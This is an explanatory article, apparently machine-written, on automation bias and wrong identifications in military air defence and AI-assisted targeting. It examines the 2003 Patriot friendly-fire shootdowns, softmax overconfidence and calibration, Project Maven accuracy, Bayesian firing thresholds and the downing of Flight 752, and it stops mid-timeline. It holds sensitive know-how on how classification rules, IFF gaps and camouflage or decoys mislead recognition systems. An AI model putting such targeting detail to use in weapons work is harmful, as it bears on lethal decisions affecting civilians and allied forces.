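# Automation bias and agreement on wrong targets in AI-assisted recognition

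## Identifying a target and relying on a machine's advice

Suppose a warship's computer labels an approaching airliner hostile. The officer at the console, who has about a minute to decide, accepts the label and recommends firing without looking at a second screen within reach, which shows the aircraft climbing along a civil air route.

The officer has shown automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Much of the early research studied airline pilots, but the bias can arise wherever people use decision-support systems, which gather and rank information and recommend an action that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such software to label aircraft and to list buildings for attack, and police forces use it to search photographs for a suspect's face. Part of the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes.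 When the person endorses a mistake, the result is a wrong agreement, in which two or more people or systems make the same mistaken identification.

Such agreements have killed people. US Army crews shot down two allied aircraft with Patriot missiles in 2003, and researchers attribute those deaths partly to trust in the machine. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, although their computer had correct information about the aircraft. People also reject correct machine advice, which can be just as deadly when a crew dismisses a real missile as a false alarm.

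### One contact, from detection to firing

Air-defence crews begin with a contact, which is something a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a US Navy training text, follows one contact as it approaches a ship. First, a receiver picks up a radar emission from over the horizon, compares it with radar parameters stored in its memory, and puts a symbol on a screen along the line the signal came from. An alarm sounds, and the person on watch tells the commanding officer while radio links carry the same information to the other ships in the group. The ship's long-range search radar begins to pick up the aircraft only after this. The crew therefore has a machine's tentative identification of the aircraft before knowing how far away it is.

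Next the computer joins successive radar returns into a track, the system's record of one moving object. It works out the object's course and speed, and its altitude if the radar measures height. People mostly watch at this stage. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, the crew can switch on a rule that removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists this rule among the jobs the crew can hand over to the system. If the rule removes the track of a real aircraft, nobody watching that display has a reason to consider that aircraft.

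Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as a fighter, an airliner, a cruise missile or a flock of birds. The machine compares speed, height and emissions with stored patterns, and a person may add a pilot's sighting or information heard over the radio. Identification determines whose side the object is on. Military writers do not always distinguish the two terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for air defence, uses "classification" for the friendly-or-hostile label. The usual identification labels are friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown, and crews assign them in two ways.

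Positive identification relies on evidence about the object itself: a pilot's view of it, its point of origin, a position report over a secure radio that matches the radar contact, or the coded reply that a friendly aircraft's transponder sends to an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and a crew may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks these rules and has not been positively identified. The doctrine also allows a crew to apply one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of both shooting friendly aircraft and protecting enemy ones.

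Either a person or the machine can assign the label. The Joint Chiefs list Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can assign it automatically. They say automatic identification saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy aircraft being mistaken for a friendly one.

Approval comes next, and doctrine divides it. A commander with identification authority may assign the label. One with commit authority may order a unit to get ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track the target. Neither power includes permission to shoot, which takes engagement authority under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire and who must approve it. Even where one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs treat the decision to engage as a separate one.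 They also leave the commander to weigh confidence in the identification against the cost of getting it wrong. Under a mass attack, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that no missile gets through. (The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition in April 2023. The change to the definition of combat identification that the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records is the replacement of "attaining" by "achieving".)

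How much of the last step falls to a person depends on the setting the crew has chosen. Aegis and Patriot offer much the same range, which Kahn and colleagues set side by side:

| Setting | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object and supplies its location, speed, emissions and IFF response | Weighs these and assigns the label |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the label from the same kinds of data | Watches the labels and decides what to do about them |
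| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threatening targets and presents them to the crew | Gives the order to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at whatever meets set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

In the last row, a person agrees by doing nothing. In the row above it, a person must act before anything leaves the launcher, but how much safer this makes the system depends on the crew. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

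### What IFF can and cannot show

Despite its name, "identification friend or foe" equipment can identify only friends. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a description by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), calls the encrypted military version a cooperative system, meaning that it works only if the other aircraft takes part. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right equipment and the current codes to send one.

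An aircraft may fail to reply because it is hostile, because its transponder is broken or switched off, because its crew loaded the wrong code, or because the ship's own interrogator is faulty. Some light civilian aircraft carry no transponder. Airliners do, and military interrogators can read the civilian reply, but that reply is unencrypted, so it is evidence that an aircraft is civilian, but not proof.

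Crews still have to act when no reply comes. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, told sailors that the IFF equipment might well be at fault and that they should get as many air units as possible onto the contact. If time ran short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule is defensible for a ship under threat, but it adds no evidence about what the contact is. An officer further up the chain who sees only the label "hostile" may not know whether it came from a sensor reading or a deadline. How much a missing reply should change a crew's opinion depends on how often harmless aircraft also fail to reply.

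### Recognition in seconds and recognition over years

An air-defence crew recognises a moving object from live sensors in seconds or minutes, whereas planners who strike fixed sites often rely on a database. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for choosing targets, separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, regional commands keep databases and folders on sites they know to exist. Staff vet and validate each target and place it on a target list or a restricted list, and they keep a separate no-strike list. Some strikes then have a fixed time, while others wait on call until the target appears.

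Dynamic targeting usually concerns the current 24 hours. It covers targets that were on a list but not in the current plan, and targets that nobody expected to find. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike.

More time to check a target does not always make the check better. An officer watching a track can at least see it turn away, but an analyst with a target folder may spend weeks confirming that the folder agrees with the database it was compiled from. If a barracks has become a school, an old record will still list it as a barracks.

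### The names of the errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a battery commander fires at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile. An omission error is failing to act or notice because the machine gave no alert, as when a sentry misses a drone in plain view on a camera feed because the radar did not flag it. These terms suit a machine that advises better than one that fires, because neither quite covers an operator who follows the machine's output by doing nothing and letting a wrong automatic launch go ahead.

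Complacency is closely related to automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) adopt an older definition from the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, in which people are complacent when they detect fewer of a system's malfunctions with the automation running than when they do the job by hand. A radar operator is complacent in this sense if they would have spotted two aircraft merging into one track while plotting manually but miss it with the automatic tracker on.

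Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when that advice is correct or more reliable than the alternative. A gunner who has seen the system mistake a bird for a drone may later dismiss a correct warning. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and others on how people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms human judgment. They treat aversion and automation bias as two forms of badly calibrated trust, and they caution against assuming that people always trust the machine too much.

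Jovchevski and colleagues count a commission error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was accessible. By this they mean that a person trained for the job, making their best mental effort, could have recognised the evidence as contradicting the machine. If the evidence was somewhere in the system but design or workload put it out of practical reach, the mistake is not automation bias. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction is biased if the instruments visibly conflict with it, but only misinformed if nothing contradicts it.

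This condition matters a great deal in air defence. A crew with a minute to act and several screens to read may have had the contrary evidence available but no fair chance to use it. Blame then shifts from the operator to whoever designed the console or set the staffing.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide the qualifying cases into two kinds, according to how the person treated the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The officer who left the second screen unread is a weak case. It would be a strong case if the officer had read the screen, seen the airliner climbing, and still recommended firing because the computer must be right.

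Some psychologists, including Mosier and Skitka, hold that people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking, which explains the weak form well. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasize excessive trust, which can also explain the strong form, where someone looks, sees the conflict and still defers. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as surrendering a judgment that the operator had a duty to make.

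Sceptics doubt that the strong form exists. An operator who is unsure of their own reading and has seen the machine do well may be reasonable in siding with it. The authors reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy and knows that the scoring software was trained on data with too few such people, but still accepts its "high risk" label. The officer's good experience with the software in general does not justify ignoring a known weakness that applies to this case.

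The example is convincing because the officer knew of the weakness. The reply is weaker when the operator lacks such knowledge. Deferring to a system that is right far more often than its operator could be the best policy, even though the system will sometimes overturn a correct human judgment. Counting each of those failures as bias would be hindsight. Jovchevski and colleagues also concede a practical difficulty that Parasuraman and Manzey had raised, which is that little evidence shows whether people who commit these errors weigh the contrary information and discount it, or see it without taking it in. Even when an accident report places the information on a screen, readers cannot tell from that alone whether the operator discounted it or failed to take it in.

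People also defer to machines for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment software was unreliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. A soldier might similarly follow a machine's label for fear of having to justify ignoring it. The cause of this deference lies in the institution, so telling people to trust machines less would not remove it.

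### Three routes to wrong agreement

When a person and a machine choose the same wrong label, the person may have copied the machine's error. Their agreement is automation bias in the strict sense only if the person did copy the machine and had access to contrary evidence.

An analyst and a piece of targeting software may agree on a wrong target because they shared an input, rather than because the analyst deferred to the software. Suppose the software marks a building as a barracks and the analyst checks the mark against a map, but both the software and the map draw on the same outdated record. The analyst did look, and might have reached the same answer without the software. Telling this analyst to be more sceptical of computers would achieve little, because the check lacked a separate source.

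In the remaining case, the machine is right, but people's expectations lead them to agree on a wrong target. Sailors expecting an attack may report a climbing airliner as a diving fighter even though the display shows the correct altitude, as Kahn and colleagues describe in the case of the *Vincennes*. The crew may have failed to take in what the display showed, so the error need not involve distrust of the machine, even though it resembles algorithm aversion.

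A wrong identification can come from both the machine's label and the crew's own expectations. A crew that expects a missile will find a wrong "missile" label easy to accept, and afterwards neither the crew nor an investigator may be able to tell how much each contributed to the mistake.

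## How a recognition system gives a confident wrong label

A recognition system's wrong label often results from choices that engineers made years earlier. Air-defence systems such as Patriot classify tracks using hand-written rules. Newer image-recognition software uses neural networks, which are programs that a computer adjusts on a large set of labelled examples until they give the right answers. Either kind of system can give a firm label to an object that its makers never considered.

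### Sorting tracks by rules

A rule-based recogniser takes measurements from a track and compares each with limits that engineers set in advance. Patriot's real limits are not public, so take an invented rule. The software labels a track an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own emissions, if the track passes four tests:

1. Its speed lies between 200 and 1,000 metres per second.
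2. It is losing height.
3. Its heading points within ten degrees of the battery's radar.
4. It has not answered an IFF query.

A track that fails any test gets another label or stays unknown. A fighter returning at 250 metres per second and descending towards an airfield beside the battery passes the first three tests, so its label depends entirely on its transponder. If the transponder has failed, the screen shows a missile, because none of the four tests can distinguish a missile from a fighter that cannot reply.

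Engineers could raise the minimum speed to 400 metres per second, which would exclude this fighter but also any slower missile. Where they set the limit depends on which missiles they expect and how much harm a missed one would do, which here could include the loss of the radar and the people near it. A track that barely meets every limit gets the same symbol on the screen as one in the middle of every range, so the crew would have to call up the measurements to notice the difference.

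In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls such rules brittle, meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the contractor told him that Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered air, where Hawley considers misclassification much more likely.

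When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. In Hawley's view, the Army came out of the war with more trust in the automatic mode than the results justified.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Greenwich time, the date some accounts use), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot began to descend, and killed both airmen.

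The RAF's Board of Inquiry traced the label to Patriot's classification criteria. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Board's findings, the criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft started its descent towards the airfield. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

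The Board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's transponder in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF then in use, would have prevented both the false missile label and the shot. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures produced no cockpit warning. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

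All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded its codes. It is unclear whether a transponder without power could have responded in that mode. The Board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery may have lacked the codes because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which left it able to reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. The Board judged that with a fuller picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was also keeping to the published speeds and heights for its return, which procedural identification depends on. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where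 the Patriot batteries stood or which way their missiles would fly.

The crew had about one minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. FlightGlobal gives the range of the shot as 25 kilometres and describes the operators as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew can complete its training without being taught to question a missile symbol.

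US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation than the RAF Board. It said that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. The longer list is more useful because repairing the transponder would have left Patriot's broad criteria in place for the next aircraft that failed to reply.

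It is doubtful whether this counts as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' test, which requires that contrary evidence be accessible. The crew trusted the label, but judging by the Board's findings, they had little evidence to contradict it.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

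Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters that directed the batteries. The center also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected the jet, judged it to be a missile, and decided that the battery was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the center ordered two missiles launched. They killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

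CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes a case in which an E-3C, a long-range radar surveillance aircraft, was tracking a group of jets and reporting them as friendly. A Patriot missile system was tracking the same jets as unknowns and did not link its tracks to the E-3C's. It then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. The operator ordered the batteries into operate mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. CNA faults the operator for giving that order without examining the track and for not monitoring the available information, which included the friendly identification. If the operator had time to look, this would be a case of weak automation bias.

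In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference in the radar produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It found no missile where the track had been and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

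These accounts put the error at different stages. In CNA's account, the system detected a real aircraft but labelled it wrongly, and linking Patriot's track to the E-3C's could have corrected the label. In Hawley's, the false missile track was separate from the jet's and would have been on the screen even if the jet had been correctly labelled "friendly". Central Command's finding that both batteries detected the jet itself fits CNA's account better, though press reports give Hawley's some support. Riggs (2004) had already asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system contributed to White's death. A news report held by the AI Incident Database quotes CBS on Patriot operators who saw spurious targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles, some of which did not exist. Such reports make a false track plausible that day but don't show that one occurred.

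CNA and Hawley agree that a person changed a setting and the machine then fired. The commanders' second check was therefore reduced to one order, and the person who gave it may not have understood its effect. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

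### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, compared these errors with the volume of air traffic. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill someone.

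The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the crews' training to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war. It also found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radars lacked the links to routinely share and match their tracks, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Commanders tended to assume that this sharing took place. Poor information endangered the batteries too. A US F-16 pilot who was alerted that a radar had targeted the aircraft assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired at a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt.

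Patriot's record looks much better per sortie than per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts eleven engagements in the war, so those two make up 18 per cent. The second figure is closer to what a crew looking at a missile symbol needs, because they have to judge how often such a symbol is wrong.

The automation also did the job the Army bought it for. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine missiles as destroyed. The Defense Science Board counts eight as certain successes and the ninth as probable, and reports that none of the missiles did damage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time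 to ask for permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. If one had, the crew might not have been able to act on a correct warning.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness is a problem of design rather than of operators, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Tornado's loss supports the point about design, since no operator could have tightened the criteria in a minute. The claim about oversight is too strong, because commanders changed how they used Patriot within days of the loss, although under the new arrangement an order to get ready also worked as an order to fire. The underlying brittleness persisted. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded Patriot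 software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Sorting images with a trained network

Nobody could write a rule for every way a tank might look from above, so developers let a network learn from examples. They collect thousands of images and label each with a class from a fixed list. The network converts an image into numbers for the brightness of each point, then multiplies and adds these through many layers to produce one raw score for each class. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches, and later ones to combinations such as a turret on a hull. After each batch of training images, a program measures how far the scores were from the correct labels and adjusts the multipliers slightly to reduce the error. The same method works on radar returns or sound, with different kinds of numbers as input.

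A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. For a class with raw score *z*, the share is *e* to the power *z*, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the classes. Suppose the list contains only tank, truck and bus, and their raw scores for an image are 4, 1 and −2. The shares are about 0.95 for tank, 0.05 for truck and almost nothing for bus, and the operator sees "tank, 0.95".

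If the next picture shows a combine harvester, which is not on the list, the shares must still add up to 1, so they go to tank, truck and bus. The raw scores might all be low, say −6, −9 and −12, because the harvester resembles none of them closely. Tank still gets 0.95, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, which are the same as before. The 0.95 only compares tank with truck and bus, so the operator cannot tell from it whether the object is any of the three.

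Developers can add a class called "other", or have the software withhold any label whose score falls below a threshold such as 0.9. Both measures catch some unfamiliar objects, but the network learns "other" from examples the developers thought of, and the harvester's score of 0.95 would pass the threshold. Hand-written rules have the advantage that a track matching no rule can stay unknown, but the Tornado matched a rule written for something else.

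### Why 0.95 need not mean 95 per cent

People tend to read a score of 0.95 as a 95 per cent chance that the label is right. This is correct only if the software is calibrated, meaning that among all images scored *p*, it labels a share *p* correctly. To test calibration, developers take images with known labels that they kept out of training, group them by score, and count how many the software labelled correctly in each group. If 1,000 images scored about 0.95 and the software labelled only 800 of them correctly, it is overconfident at that level.

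Training can make a network overconfident. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the correct class. This error is 0.051 for a score of 0.95 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99, so training can keep reducing it by raising the scores of images the network already gets right. A large network may fit its training images almost perfectly, with scores close to 1. It makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores can remain nearly as high.

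One simple repair is to divide all the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax, with the constant chosen so that the resulting scores match accuracy on images kept out of training. Dividing by 2 lowers the tank's share in the example from 0.95 to about 0.79. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label is still "tank". The operator sees a score that better reflects the system's accuracy, but the repair doesn't correct any wrong labels.

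Even a well-calibrated confidence score is an average across images. Suppose 1,000 images each score 0.95, of which 900 show desert and 100 show forest. If the software labels 891 of the desert images and 59 of the forest images correctly, it is right on 950 of the 1,000, which matches the score. But an officer working in the forest would see the same 0.95 on labels that are wrong about four times in ten.

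### Snow, forest and camouflage

Accuracy falls in new surroundings because training reinforces any feature that helps separate the classes, even one that has little to do with the object. If most of the tanks in the training images are dark shapes on pale sand, the network can reduce its error by using the contrast with the sand as well as the turret, and it may come to depend on both. Snow replaces the sand, trees break up the outline, and netting covers the edges that the early layers respond to. The network still gives every class a share based on whatever features remain, and the largest share can stay high.

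An enemy can also cause such a change deliberately, by painting vehicles in an unfamiliar pattern or building decoys with the features a network has probably learned. More training images from forests and snowfields would help in those settings, but they would not cover a paint scheme that nobody has used yet.

Hand-written rules can fail in the same way, as Safeguard's logic did in the more cluttered air where Patriot operated. A programmer can read a rule and see that its limits are too broad, but the equivalent weakness in a network is spread over many multipliers, so developers usually find it by testing the software on images from the new setting.

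### What tests of military software have found

The best-known accuracy figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, it was first deployed to the Middle East that December, with software for footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. The news site Defense One reported that a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

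Press accounts from early 2024 reported a lower accuracy for Maven. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. At those rates, the software made about two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts. Its training images came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other terrain.

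The fall from 80 to 60 per cent does not show that Maven got worse. The earlier figure comes from one type of drone and a few broad classes in the Middle East, and the later one from a different test of a system that by then also analysed satellite images. A single percentage treats overlooking a tank and labelling a bus as a tank as the same kind of error, although the consequences are very different. It also does not show how often a "tank" label is right, which depends partly on how many tanks are in view.

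The 60 per cent figure comes from tests reported in 2024, and the software may have become much more accurate since then. Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the platform existed. The number of strikes is a measure of speed and is no evidence of better accuracy, and outsiders have no good basis for estimating how accurate the software is now.

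The human analysts' 84 per cent is not a high standard either, since it means they were wrong about one time in six. CNA found that misidentification, often by people judging for themselves, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. It also describes an attack by two American A-10 pilots near Basra on 28 March 2003. The pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles, but their controller told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots, who had been expecting to find rockets, concluded that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. Once the controller had wrongly ruled out friendly vehicles, the pilots chose the likeliest remaining explanation, much as a network chooses the likeliest label on its list when the correct one is missing.

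## How an unconfirmed alert lowers the evidence needed to fire

The controller near Basra led the A-10 pilots to see rockets without telling them anything new about the orange objects. A missile alert can similarly lead an air-defence crew to expect more of the aircraft on their screen to be hostile, so they need less evidence to fire at one, even though the alert contains no information about any particular aircraft. If the alert is false and nobody withdraws it, the crew continues to accept weak evidence without good reason.

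### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of objects in view that are hostile, before the crew considers any evidence about a particular object. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the object is hostile than if it is not. If 60 per cent of enemy missiles approach a launcher from the west but only 3 per cent of harmless aircraft do, an approach from the west has a likelihood ratio of 20.

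Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

If 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 999. A sensor reading with a likelihood ratio of 20 changes them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. The reading is fairly strong evidence, yet a crew that fired at every such contact would fire at a harmless one about 49 times out of 50.

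Now suppose headquarters warns of incoming missiles, and the crew reasonably concludes that 1 contact in 10 is hostile. The odds start at 1 to 9. With the same aircraft and sensor, the same reading raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69 per cent.

The alert may be false. If it has only an even chance of being true, the base rate is halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, or about 5 per cent, and the same reading gives about a 52 per cent chance of a missile. That is higher than about 35 per cent, the midpoint between the results for a true alert (69) and a false one (2), because the reading is also evidence about the alert. Suspicious readings are more common when missiles are present, so seeing one raises the probability that the alert is true from 50 to 74 per cent. That inference is sound, but when the alert is false, an airliner that happens to look like a missile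 still makes it more believable, and the crew will then be readier to suspect the next airliner too.

### The firing threshold

How sure a crew should be before it fires depends on the harm each mistake would do. The crew does not need to be certain, or even to think the contact is probably hostile. In signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, firing at something harmless is a false alarm, and holding fire at something hostile is a miss.

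Let *q* be the probability that the contact is hostile, given all the evidence. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm, while holding fire has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss. The crew should fire when holding is the costlier choice. Writing *q* in terms of the base rate *p* and the likelihood ratio gives the rule:

*fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

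Suppose a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 999 divided by 10, or about 100, so the crew should hold fire at a likelihood ratio of 20. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the threshold is 9 divided by 10, or 0.9. The crew should then fire even if the sensor reading is equally likely to come from a missile or an airliner (a likelihood ratio of 1), and in some cases even if it is slightly more likely to come from an airliner.

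A simple model shows how much this changes the results. Suppose a sensor gives each contact a single score. Harmless contacts score 0 on average and hostile ones 2, and both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a score *x*, the likelihood ratio is *e* to the power (2*x* − 2). If the crew follows the firing rule, the alert has these effects:

| What the crew believes | Threshold | Hostile contacts fired at | Harmless contacts fired at |
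|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Alert with an even chance of being true | 1.9 | 75% | 9% |
| Alert certainly true | 0.9 | 85% | 17% |

The sensor is equally good in all three rows. When the alert is true, the crew stops 85 per cent of the missiles instead of 10 per cent, which is why armed forces issue alerts on incomplete information. When the alert is false, a crew that believes it fires at about one harmless contact in six.

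The threshold depends heavily on how bad a miss is compared with a mistaken shot. Treating a miss as ten times worse is easier to defend when a mistaken shot would likely hit a stray drone than when it would hit a full airliner. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold under a fully believed alert rises from 0.9 to 9, which a reading of 20 still passes. If shooting down the airliner would be ten times worse than letting the missile through, the threshold is 90, and the crew should hold fire. The rule also assumes that the crew must decide now, but if the missile is still far enough away, waiting ten seconds for a better reading can be better than either choice.

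No crew does these calculations at a console, but they show that even a perfectly rational crew would fire on very little evidence if it believed the alert and dreaded missing a real attack. When such a crew shoots down an airliner, part of the fault may lie with whoever issued the alert or failed to withdraw it.

### Flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport at 6.12 a.m. on 8 January 2020. About three minutes later, an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died. Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) followed that June and drew on public material and classified intelligence.

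At about 2 a.m. that night, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to hit back, and the Guard moved mobile launchers into position around Tehran. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1 that carries its own radars and short-range missiles, reached a site west of the city at about midnight.

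Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the air-defence network detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned all units. The Government of Canada quotes him as saying that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". The United States fired no cruise missiles at Iran that night, so the alerts were false. The Canadian timeline does not record anyone confirming or cancelling them.

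Civil flights continued throughout. Iran's military had judged the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy to be "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, but "low" for departures from Imam Khomeini. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was that the military had to approve each departure before the aircraft started its engines, which it did at 5.55. The flight was due to leave at 5.15 but took off almost an hour late after the airline unloaded some baggage, so an operator relying on the timetable alone would not have expected it.

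The last minutes went as follows, according to the Government of Canada, which takes most of the times from Iranian reports and found no reason to doubt them:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies the aircraft as a threat | Iranian reports |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination centre | Iranian reports only; the centre's recordings contain no such message |
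| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | Iranian reports; security cameras filmed both launches |
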